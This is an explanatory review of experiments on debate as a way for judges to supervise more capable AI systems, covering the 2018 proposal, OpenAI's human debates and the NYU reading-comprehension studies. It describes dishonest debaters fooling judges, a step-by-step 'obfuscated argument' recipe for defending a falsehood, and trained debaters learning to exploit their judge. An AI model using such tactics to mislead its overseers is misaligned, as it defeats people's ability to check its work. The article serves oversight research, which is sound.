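# How experiments have changed the verdict on debate as a way to supervise AI

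## What debate is supposed to do and how it is tested

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Since 2022, several groups have tested it on questions in ordinary language and reached different conclusions about whether it helps the judge.

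Debate is meant to help people judge AI work that they can't easily check themselves. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a company that asks an AI agent a research question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its working context. The agent runs for twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, which would have taken a person one or two weeks. Someone at the company then has to decide whether the paper is right. Checking it properly might take about as long as the work itself, and more time may not help if the agent understands the subject better than anyone on the staff.

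The decision matters because it feeds back into training. Developers commonly tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the scorers cannot tell true answers from false ones, this procedure teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Research on scalable oversight looks for a better method. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable labels, rewards or critiques in a way that still works after the models pass human level.

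### The 2018 game

Both debaters see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, she resigns. The debaters have followed a single line of argument, without comparing beaches, prices or flight times. If both are strong and pick their best replies, the outcome is evidence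 about all the lines they might have followed, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

Some mathematics supports the hope for debate. Suppose the judge is a procedure H that returns yes or no, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle only what H(q) settles. If one system may offer a supporting argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that makes H return yes", which make up the class called NP. With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins if she has an argument that makes H return yes whatever her opponent replies. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the class is PSPACE, all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe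 that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how debate can let a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, which is more than the judge can count. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting it from her total gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, but Alice's only safe course is to give the true total at the start.

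Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge is sure to get the last small step right. With human judges and ordinary language, the proposal rests on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if this claim holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone). Experiments are needed to test whether the claim holds in a given setting, and Irving and colleagues themselves worried, among other things, that judges might simply believe what they want to hear.

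A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned that worry into a guess about judge skill. They suggested that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths or weaknesses, so that the arguments correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability, while debaters win by exploiting the mistakes of judges below it. The threshold was an intuition, and they thought it might vary widely between questions.

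### Six pixels

The first experiment used images because the language models of 2018 were not capable enough to debate in natural language. Irving and colleagues showed two debating programs a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal. They had already trained the judge to identify digits from randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. Without the debaters, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

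In the debate, one program defended the true digit and the other a false one. Each declared its digit first, then they took turns uncovering pixels, and the program whose digit the judge rated more likely won. The lying program could try all nine false digits on every image and needed only one to succeed. Even so, the honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, gives the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

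The honest program's success depended heavily on the liar having to declare its digit in advance. Without that requirement, the liar could profit from any wrong guess, and the honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies mostly involved eights and nines. For example, a 5 easily passed for an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could uncover only pixels on the stroke. The natural way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to uncover a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rule did not allow.

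A search program, not a trained model, chose the debaters' moves in this experiment. It had free access to the judge and explored 10,000 continuations before each move, which comes close to perfect play, and the debaters could reveal only true pixel values. The result therefore describes near-ideal debaters before a judge whose main handicap is missing information. In a version for people, two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the honest side also won most of the informal games. Irving and Askell distrusted that result because people find it hard to lie quickly, so a judge could win just by demanding many details at speed.

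### Training a debater and testing a judge

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. Copies of the model debate each other (self-play), and the judge's verdict supplies the reward. Over many games, the model should learn that honest answers win. After that, it can give its answer without a debate.

Most experiments since then have had people or existing models argue, and counted how often the judge picks the right answer. This is a reasonable thing to check first, because a judge who picks wrong answers would reward wrong answers in training too. But it is an indirect test, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges, because the theory promises accurate supervision only after training against the judge is complete. A model told to defend a falsehood has not learned over thousands of games which arguments fool this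 particular judge, and its honest opponent has not practised exposing them. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the same gap, noting that supervisors could reach higher accuracy with debate, but that the aim was to make the models themselves more accurate. A few groups have trained debaters, with some gains, but some of the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

Experiments also need a baseline for the judge's accuracy after a debate. The simplest is direct question answering, in which the judge sees the question and picks one of the candidate answers without hearing any arguments. If judges are no more accurate after a debate, the debate didn't help them.

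Michael and colleagues added a second comparison, consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in ordinary use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

In both debate and consultancy, the experimenter usually assigns the sides. One debater defends the right answer and the other the wrong one, while a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This departs from the 2018 game, in which nobody has to lie. Assigning sides ensures that the judge sees dishonest arguments, and that a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF. A real assistant may well be right more than half the time, which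 is one reason Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. To measure how much a protocol would amplify a model's existing mistakes, Kenton and colleagues also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

### Questions with an answer key

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but experimenters need to know the correct answers to count how often the judge reaches them. Irving and Askell note that developers with a source of truth could train on it directly and skip the debate, but without one they could not tell whether the debate had reached the truth. Experimenters therefore pick questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. The false answer has to be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will, for example,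 they can argue forever without giving the judge a way to decide who is right.

The general form of this design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), which calls it sandwiching. The model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts only grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues use the example of people with no medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model. In their experiment, as in most debate experiments, an answer key replaces the experts.

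Cotra argues that success on questions with an answer key should carry over to questions without one. If a method works in several fields and for supervisors of several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to fail when the model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This argument is persuasive for small improvements in the model, but much less so for a system far beyond any expert.

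Most of the early debate experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test how well models understand long documents. It holds 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them fiction, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To find the hard questions, Pang and colleagues gave some readers 45 seconds with the text and others unlimited time. A question counts as hard if most of the readers with 45 seconds got it wrong and those with unlimited time got it right. About half of the questions qualify. When three new readers took their time, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

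An experimenter can use a story like this to create an expert and a novice by deciding who may read it. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters have the full text, while the judge sees only the short passages they quote, which the system confirms are genuine. The judge may be as clever as the debaters but has been able to see less of the text, a gap called an information asymmetry.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a forty-line program works on every input. The judge can see the whole program but cannot follow it. This is a visible-task setting, in which the judge and debaters have the same information but differ in skill, a difference called a capability gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) used tasks of this kind, specifically code and logic problems whose answers a computer can verify.

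If the judge cannot read the story, a debater can settle a dispute about it by quoting the right sentence, which gives the judge new information. A judge who is checking a program can already see all of it, so the debater has to show the flaw, perhaps by naming an input on which the program fails, and the judge has to be able to trace what happens to that input. Without the story, a judge can do little better than guess, so direct question answering is an easy baseline to beat. A judge who can see the program may already do fairly well alone, and a skilful argument for the wrong answer can make the judge's answer worse.

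Irving and colleagues knew they were exchanging a gap in reasoning for a gap in knowledge, writing that "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'". Kenton and colleagues call a judge who cannot see the text artificially limited, and expect future systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. By 2023 Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, was asking for questions on which careful, well-equipped judges would still need the debaters, unlike QuALITY questions, which a judge can answer by reading the story.

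The main verdicts so far, in order:

- 2022: Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help human judges with QuALITY questions.
- November 2023: Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with practised human debaters than with consultants, but saw no such difference with AI debaters.
- February 2024: Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not read the text.
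- July 2024: Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned-side consultancy on every task, but beat direct question answering consistently only when the text was hidden.
- September 2024: Arnesen and colleagues found that self-play training of debaters made judges more accurate.
- May 2026: Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on code and logic if the critic could tell right from wrong answers better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims.
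- 2026: Wells and colleagues found that training against a weaker judge improved mathematical answers, while debaters also learned to exploit the judge.
- October 2026: Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate made human judges more accurate and mostly failed to do the same for weaker models.

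## The first human experiments and their null results

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people to see whether a layperson could get correct answers out of experts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the set-up in *Writeup* (2020). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require conceptual understanding but little calculation. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. This was a visible-task setting, because the judge could read the whole question and lacked only the knowledge of physics.

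The team first planned to show transcripts to crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: judges who had seen no arguments, and judges who had seen a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The crowdworkers rushed, but the debates also failed to work reliably with very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then dropped the baselines and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. This was much harder than beating a baseline, since a debate that raised a judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% would still miss the target.

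Dishonest debaters often got away with evasion. When asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, one debater asked what "varying" meant and replied with another question. In response, the team required each round to address one disputed claim from the previous round, and the judge to rule only on the last, narrow dispute. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. "The iceberg's displacement" might or might not include the air bubble, and a debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. To prevent this, the team let debaters cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, who didn't know how the argument had developed since.

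### An error that nobody can find

These rules did not solve another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step, and the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either.

The prime-counting game from 2018 works because Bob can count the primes in each half of the range, so he knows which of Alice's figures is false. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, to show what happens when the opponent lacks that knowledge. A quick test can prove that the number has smaller factors without revealing them. A liar who says it has none picks some value X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but an opponent who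 could reliably tell which could also factor the number. If the opponent guesses, the liar splits the chosen range again, and almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

They also give a recipe in pure logic. To defend a false statement F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The liar then splits both claims in a similar way, which leaves one false claim among four. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims with a single error, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

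A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano set out honest answers to two of the physics puzzles in the same step-by-step form, each had around thirty steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or misleading, the judge sees something complicated that one debater calls sound and the other says contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since the honest debater could explain that finding a factor is very hard and that failing to find one proves little. They saw no similar way to expose the misleading physics arguments, and as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every question they had studied.

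This weakens the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the honest debater's power is limited, Barnes and Christiano argue, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify, a class called MA that is probably much smaller. But their evidence consists of worked examples, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that the strategy exists and that people can carry it out, but not how often it would succeed.

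### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University took up the baseline comparison that OpenAI had dropped. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used questions from a draft of QuALITY, and made the judges non-experts by giving them too little time to read the story. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

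Bowman (2022) explains in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that people wrote the arguments because the language models of the time were weak on long texts, and skilled human writers would give a better idea of whether the approach had promise. The group hired fourteen writers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each read the story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations of up to 250 characters. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who chose their answer if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published dataset holds 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

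The judges were 194 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had the writers' quotations, and could click on one to jump to its place in the text. In the third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments. In every condition they had 90 seconds with the material, then up to 30 more to choose an answer. The judges rotated through all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

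Parrish and colleagues break down the accuracy by how they had selected the wrong answer. Some were answers that most hurried readers had chosen when Pang and colleagues tested the QuALITY questions, some were answers that most unhurried readers had judged the best decoy, and about half were both.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
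|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by four to ten percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by two to five points, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

A survey of 91 judges fits this pattern. Those who said they had read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who had not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Twenty-one judges had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading. Ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges choosing its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ in length.

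There is little evidence that lack of time explains the null result. Judges who saw arguments gave half of their answers within 57 seconds, well inside the limit, and accuracy was nearly the same in pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues put more weight on the two arguments being independent of each other. Neither writer had pointed out what was wrong with the other's case, which is how a debate is supposed to expose a lie. Christiano, commenting on Bowman's post, strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to get quite complicated.

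### Adding a reply

In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the existing arguments and hired ten new writers (twelve, according to an appendix) to rebut them. Each writer saw both answers and both opening arguments, replied to one of the arguments, and could add further quotations.

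One question, chosen at random, shows what a judge had to read. It concerns *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), a science-fiction story in which four people walking on the Moon enter an alien ship that seals itself and takes off. The machine in charge says its makers want to question and examine them. One of the four, Kane, starts to strangle the narrator and threatens to kill everyone on board, and the machine agrees to turn back.

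The question is "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master. The wrong answer replaces the master with bounty hunters who are after the passengers, though there are no bounty hunters in the story.

The opening argument for the right answer quotes the machine's plea that its masters will be displeased if Kane hurts himself, then Kane's threat and the machine's surrender, and notes that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer quotes the same plea, claims that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and presents a later remark of Kane's as a hint that the masters are probably bounty hunters. In the story, Kane makes that remark because he has worked out that the machine has a conscience and he can blackmail it.

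In the replies, the writer attacking the right answer says that it hides the masters' ill intent, since they set a trap for these particular people. As proof, the writer quotes "The end of the line" and "like rabbits in a snare!" Kane says the first when he reaches a blank wall at the end of a corridor. The second is from his account of how the aliens left the ship on the Moon thousands of years earlier for whichever humans turned up, which contradicts the claim that the trap was meant for these people. The writer attacking the wrong answer repeats that there are no bounty hunters and quotes the machine's statement of what its masters want.

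The debate ends there, so the honest side cannot explain where the line about the corridor came from, and the judge cannot ask. But the judge also has the story and can click on a quotation to read the lines around it or look for any mention of a bounty hunter. A judge who gets no arguments can do the same.

Parrish and colleagues chose these judges more carefully than the crowdworkers in the first study. They hired 32 people from 144 applicants, ran a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. Each judge had up to five minutes to make a first judgment based on the opening round, and up to five more to make a second after the replies. In the comparison condition, the judges had the story and the quotations but no arguments. Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with a firm choice at either end and abstention at the midpoint.

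The payments encouraged judges to be honest about their doubts. Under the first, "simple" scheme, a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and cost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents, so judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. But judges were more confident than intended, and several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. Under a second scheme, a confident answer earned 45 cents if right and cost 55 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 20 cents, so judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

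| Payment scheme and judgment | No arguments: right / wrong / abstained | With arguments: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | 74.8% / 17.1% / 8.0% | 72.8% / 20.4% / 6.8% |
| Simple, second | 74.8% / 17.5% / 7.7% | 72.2% / 20.7% / 7.1% |
| Encouraging abstention, first | 63.3% / 13.7% / 23.0% | 60.6% / 13.3% / 26.1% |
| Encouraging abstention, second | 66.7% / 13.7% / 19.6% | 64.7% / 13.3% / 22.0% |

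Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often than judges without them, and the replies did not narrow the gap. When judges did not abstain, their first judgments were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. Under the stricter scheme, both figures were about 82%.

Parrish and colleagues tested whether any of these differences was more than chance using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the same judges' results under different conditions. They tested whether accuracy depended on having arguments, on whether the judgment was the first or the second, or on the payment scheme. They also tested for interactions, such as arguments helping under one scheme and hurting under the other. With abstentions left out, the analysis found no significant effects or interactions. A second analysis used all seven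 positions of the slider and found a significant effect only for the payment scheme (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). The 12 is normally one less than the number of people compared, which suggests that the test included only 13 judges. With so few, the analysis could have missed a gain or loss of a few points from arguments.

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, the averages ranged from 7.1 for replies defending wrong answers to 7.9 for replies defending right ones. About 90% of the replies defending right answers and 85% of those defending wrong ones clearly responded to the argument they were meant to address. The raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to disagreement, with one answer merely better or more complete than the other. They suspected that such questions made reading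 comprehension especially hard for debate. Barnes had met a similar difficulty in debates about a short story. In a comment on Bowman's post, Barnes explained that people often can't say what in a text led them to an interpretation, so they can't defend it in a debate. Barnes guessed, however, that the single-turn study failed because its debates were too shallow.

### How much the null results rule out

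The judges in both studies could skim the story and read quotations supplied by the debaters, so the arguments had to improve on both. In the single-turn study, judges who had both quotations and arguments were between one and five points more accurate than judges who had only the story. If Parrish and colleagues had counted the quotations as part of the debate, as hidden-text experiments do, they would have reported a small gain. They asked the narrower question of whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations, and found no sign that they helped these judges.

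The debates also differed greatly from the game that Irving and colleagues had proposed. The writers prepared everything in advance, nobody responded to the replies, and the judges could not ask questions. The 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, which reversed the finding, changed all of these conditions at once and also denied judges access to the story, so the reversal does not show which change mattered.

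These limits do not explain the problems in OpenAI's debates, because debaters there could answer each other and careful judges could question them for an hour. Those debates had to meet a much higher standard, and they concerned physics that the judge did not understand, so a well-chosen quotation could not settle them. OpenAI's results are more worrying for anyone who hopes to use debate on problems beyond the judge's skill, but they are much less well measured.

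The titles of the two papers by Parrish and colleagues say that debate does not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, but their conclusions are mostly narrower. In the first paper, they write that the study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate, and in the second, that debate might still help with highly technical tasks. The second paper also goes further than its title by calling debate potentially harmful to accuracy, based on a difference that was not statistically significant. Bowman, an author of both, called the first result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. After the second, Bowman wrote that the group remained hopeful about debate in general, but not for this task or under such tight limits on time and discussion.

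## Practised human debaters and a hidden text

After its two null results, the group at New York University kept the task but loosened the limits on time and discussion. It began piloting longer debates on QuALITY questions in autumn 2022, and Michael and colleagues collected the sessions for their 2023 paper from February to August that year. Judges no longer saw the story, and people with competitive debating experience replaced most of the freelance writers.

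The nineteen participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. In a talk the following year, Michael said the project had hired half of the debate team.

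The questions were all about science-fiction stories. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. They excluded questions that these readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, because a debater might have won those with a single quotation.

### How a session worked

The judge read the question and two possible answers, then gave a probability for each. The stories were fiction, so general knowledge was little help, and in 91% of sessions the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns until the judge decided to stop.

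Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software checked quotations against the story and highlighted them. A full round therefore revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask questions, request particular evidence and explain what would settle the matter, and the debaters could see the judge's current probabilities. The software showed the judge both speeches at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay would have given them away.

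At the end, the judge scored log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once scored −1. A judge who asked for two more rounds and finished 90% sure scored −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Judges could expect the best score by reporting what they believed. At 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it would raise their confidence by two percentage points. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. Everyone earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and competed for places on leaderboards.

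In consultancy, the comparison condition, the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round contained as much material as a round of debate. The judge knew which answer the consultant had to defend, but not whether it was right.

One question about a spy story, *The Cool War*, shows what an opponent can add. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent with orders to switch places with an American colonel, sells small arms to the Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

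The debater with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge put the probability of that answer at 70%. The honest debater then explained that Pashkov needed an ambulance to reach the colonel in hospital, and quoted a passage in which he leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. A guard later reports finding it. The judge noted that this evidence came after the sale in the story and that the other debater hadn't contested it. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the line about disturbances. There was no opponent to mention the invoice, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues picked this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often an opponent changes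 the outcome.

### Ten points, and how sure to be of them

Michael and colleagues also ran both protocols with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, in place of the human debaters and consultants. People judged every session.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
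| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. A test of the two proportions gave p = 0.04, so a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the protocols were equally good. Judges gave 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the gap at roughly zero to 21 points. If one more consultancy had ended in the right verdict, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

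That test treats the sessions as independent, although many shared a judge or a story. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill between judges, the p-value was 0.0487. They found little sign that the choice of story or question strongly affected the outcome. However, they could not correct for having begun collecting debates four months before they developed consultancy in June 2023. By then the participants had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to handle consultants, which may have widened the gap.

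The evidence that debates were shorter is much stronger (p < 0.0001). They contained 68% as much text as consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the two. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time, and the scoring rule penalises such confident mistakes heavily. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

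Michael and colleagues recorded one or more causes for each wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An honest debater has a strong incentive to supply that evidence, but in 46% of the failed debates the honest debater did not make good use of the story. Judges overlooked a clear honest argument in 38% of the failed debates, stopped after one round in 25%, and stopped immediately after changing their minds in 8%. Faulty questions contributed to 13%.

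Michael and colleagues argue that most of the mistakes in debates are fixable, because judges can learn patience and stronger debaters will miss less evidence, whereas a stronger consultant will hide evidence better. This is plausible, but it is based on only 24 failed debates, and stronger debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. In 29% of the failures, the dishonest debater already won by exploiting the judge's mistaken intuition. Accuracy also has a ceiling, which Michael and colleagues estimate at about 92.5%, because debaters who had read the whole story sometimes found the official answer disputable or wrong. Bowman suggested in 2023 that after such an intensive effort there might be few easy gains left on QuALITY.

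### Why GPT-4 did not show the same gap

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. On a five-point scale, judges gave it 1.6 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for humans.

GPT-4 was even worse at lying. Judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant defended it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). They learned to ask it to summarise the whole story or argue for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. Michael and colleagues suspect that its training to be helpful and honest was partly responsible. Adding an opponent helps less if the judge can already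 catch the lies.

From these comparisons, Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When the students argued instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Debate would need to show this pattern to be useful for supervising ever stronger systems. But neither change was statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill, most obviously in its reluctance to deceive. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that better prompts might have made GPT-4 a stronger debater. Two kinds of debater are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests one worth testing with debaters of the same kind who vary in skill.

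### What changed after 2022

Apart from the dataset, almost everything about the design differed from the two studies by Parrish and colleagues.

| | Single-turn study, 2022 | Two-turn study, 2022 | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgment | Quoted passages only, with no time limit |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers, with new ones for the replies | Mostly competitive debaters |
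| Exchange | One argument per answer | One argument and one reply per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Length | 500 characters, plus up to three quotations | The same, plus the replies | 750 characters per turn, including quotations |
| Judge's part | Reads | Reads | Asks questions and shows current probabilities |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 freelancers who did well in a pilot | The participants, who also debated and reviewed mistakes together |
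| Verdict | A choice of answer | A seven-point slider with abstention | A probability, with a penalty for length |
| Debaters' incentive | Bonus of 10 cents (right answer) or 50 cents (wrong answer) per judge won | Bonus of 20 or 75 cents | Place on a leaderboard |
| Comparison | Story alone, or story and quotations | Story and quotations | One consultant, wrong half the time |
| Questions | Chosen for a tempting wrong answer | From the same set | Also had to need more than a sentence or two of context |

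Michael and colleagues credit the different result to open-ended debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger knowledge gap between debaters and judge, but they did not test any of these separately.

They argue that a debater who may always have to face another round has more to lose by lying. Their debates weren't much longer in practice, averaging 2.7 rounds against two in the second 2022 study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) later reported that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between language models trained to debate. This counts against the idea that a second turn is valuable in itself, but it doesn't settle whether the threat of another round keeps debaters honest, because those debates had a fixed length.

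The pilots offer some support for letting judges speak. When judges could not intervene, debaters repeated their points, judges stayed confused about basic facts, and honest debaters often agreed to end the debate because they overestimated how clear their case was. But these are the researchers' impressions of a small pilot, for which they published no accuracy figures.

Hiding the story made the judge more dependent on the debaters. In 2022, judges who had the story and the quotations were right about three times in four without reading any arguments, while judges in 2023 started with a 50% chance of being right. Michael and colleagues understate this contrast by giving the time limit in both earlier studies as 90 seconds, when judges in the second had up to five minutes. But hiding the story can't by itself explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants' judges couldn't see it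 either and received more quotations. The amount of evidence the judge gets seems to matter less than whether someone with a reason to expose the lie helped choose that evidence.

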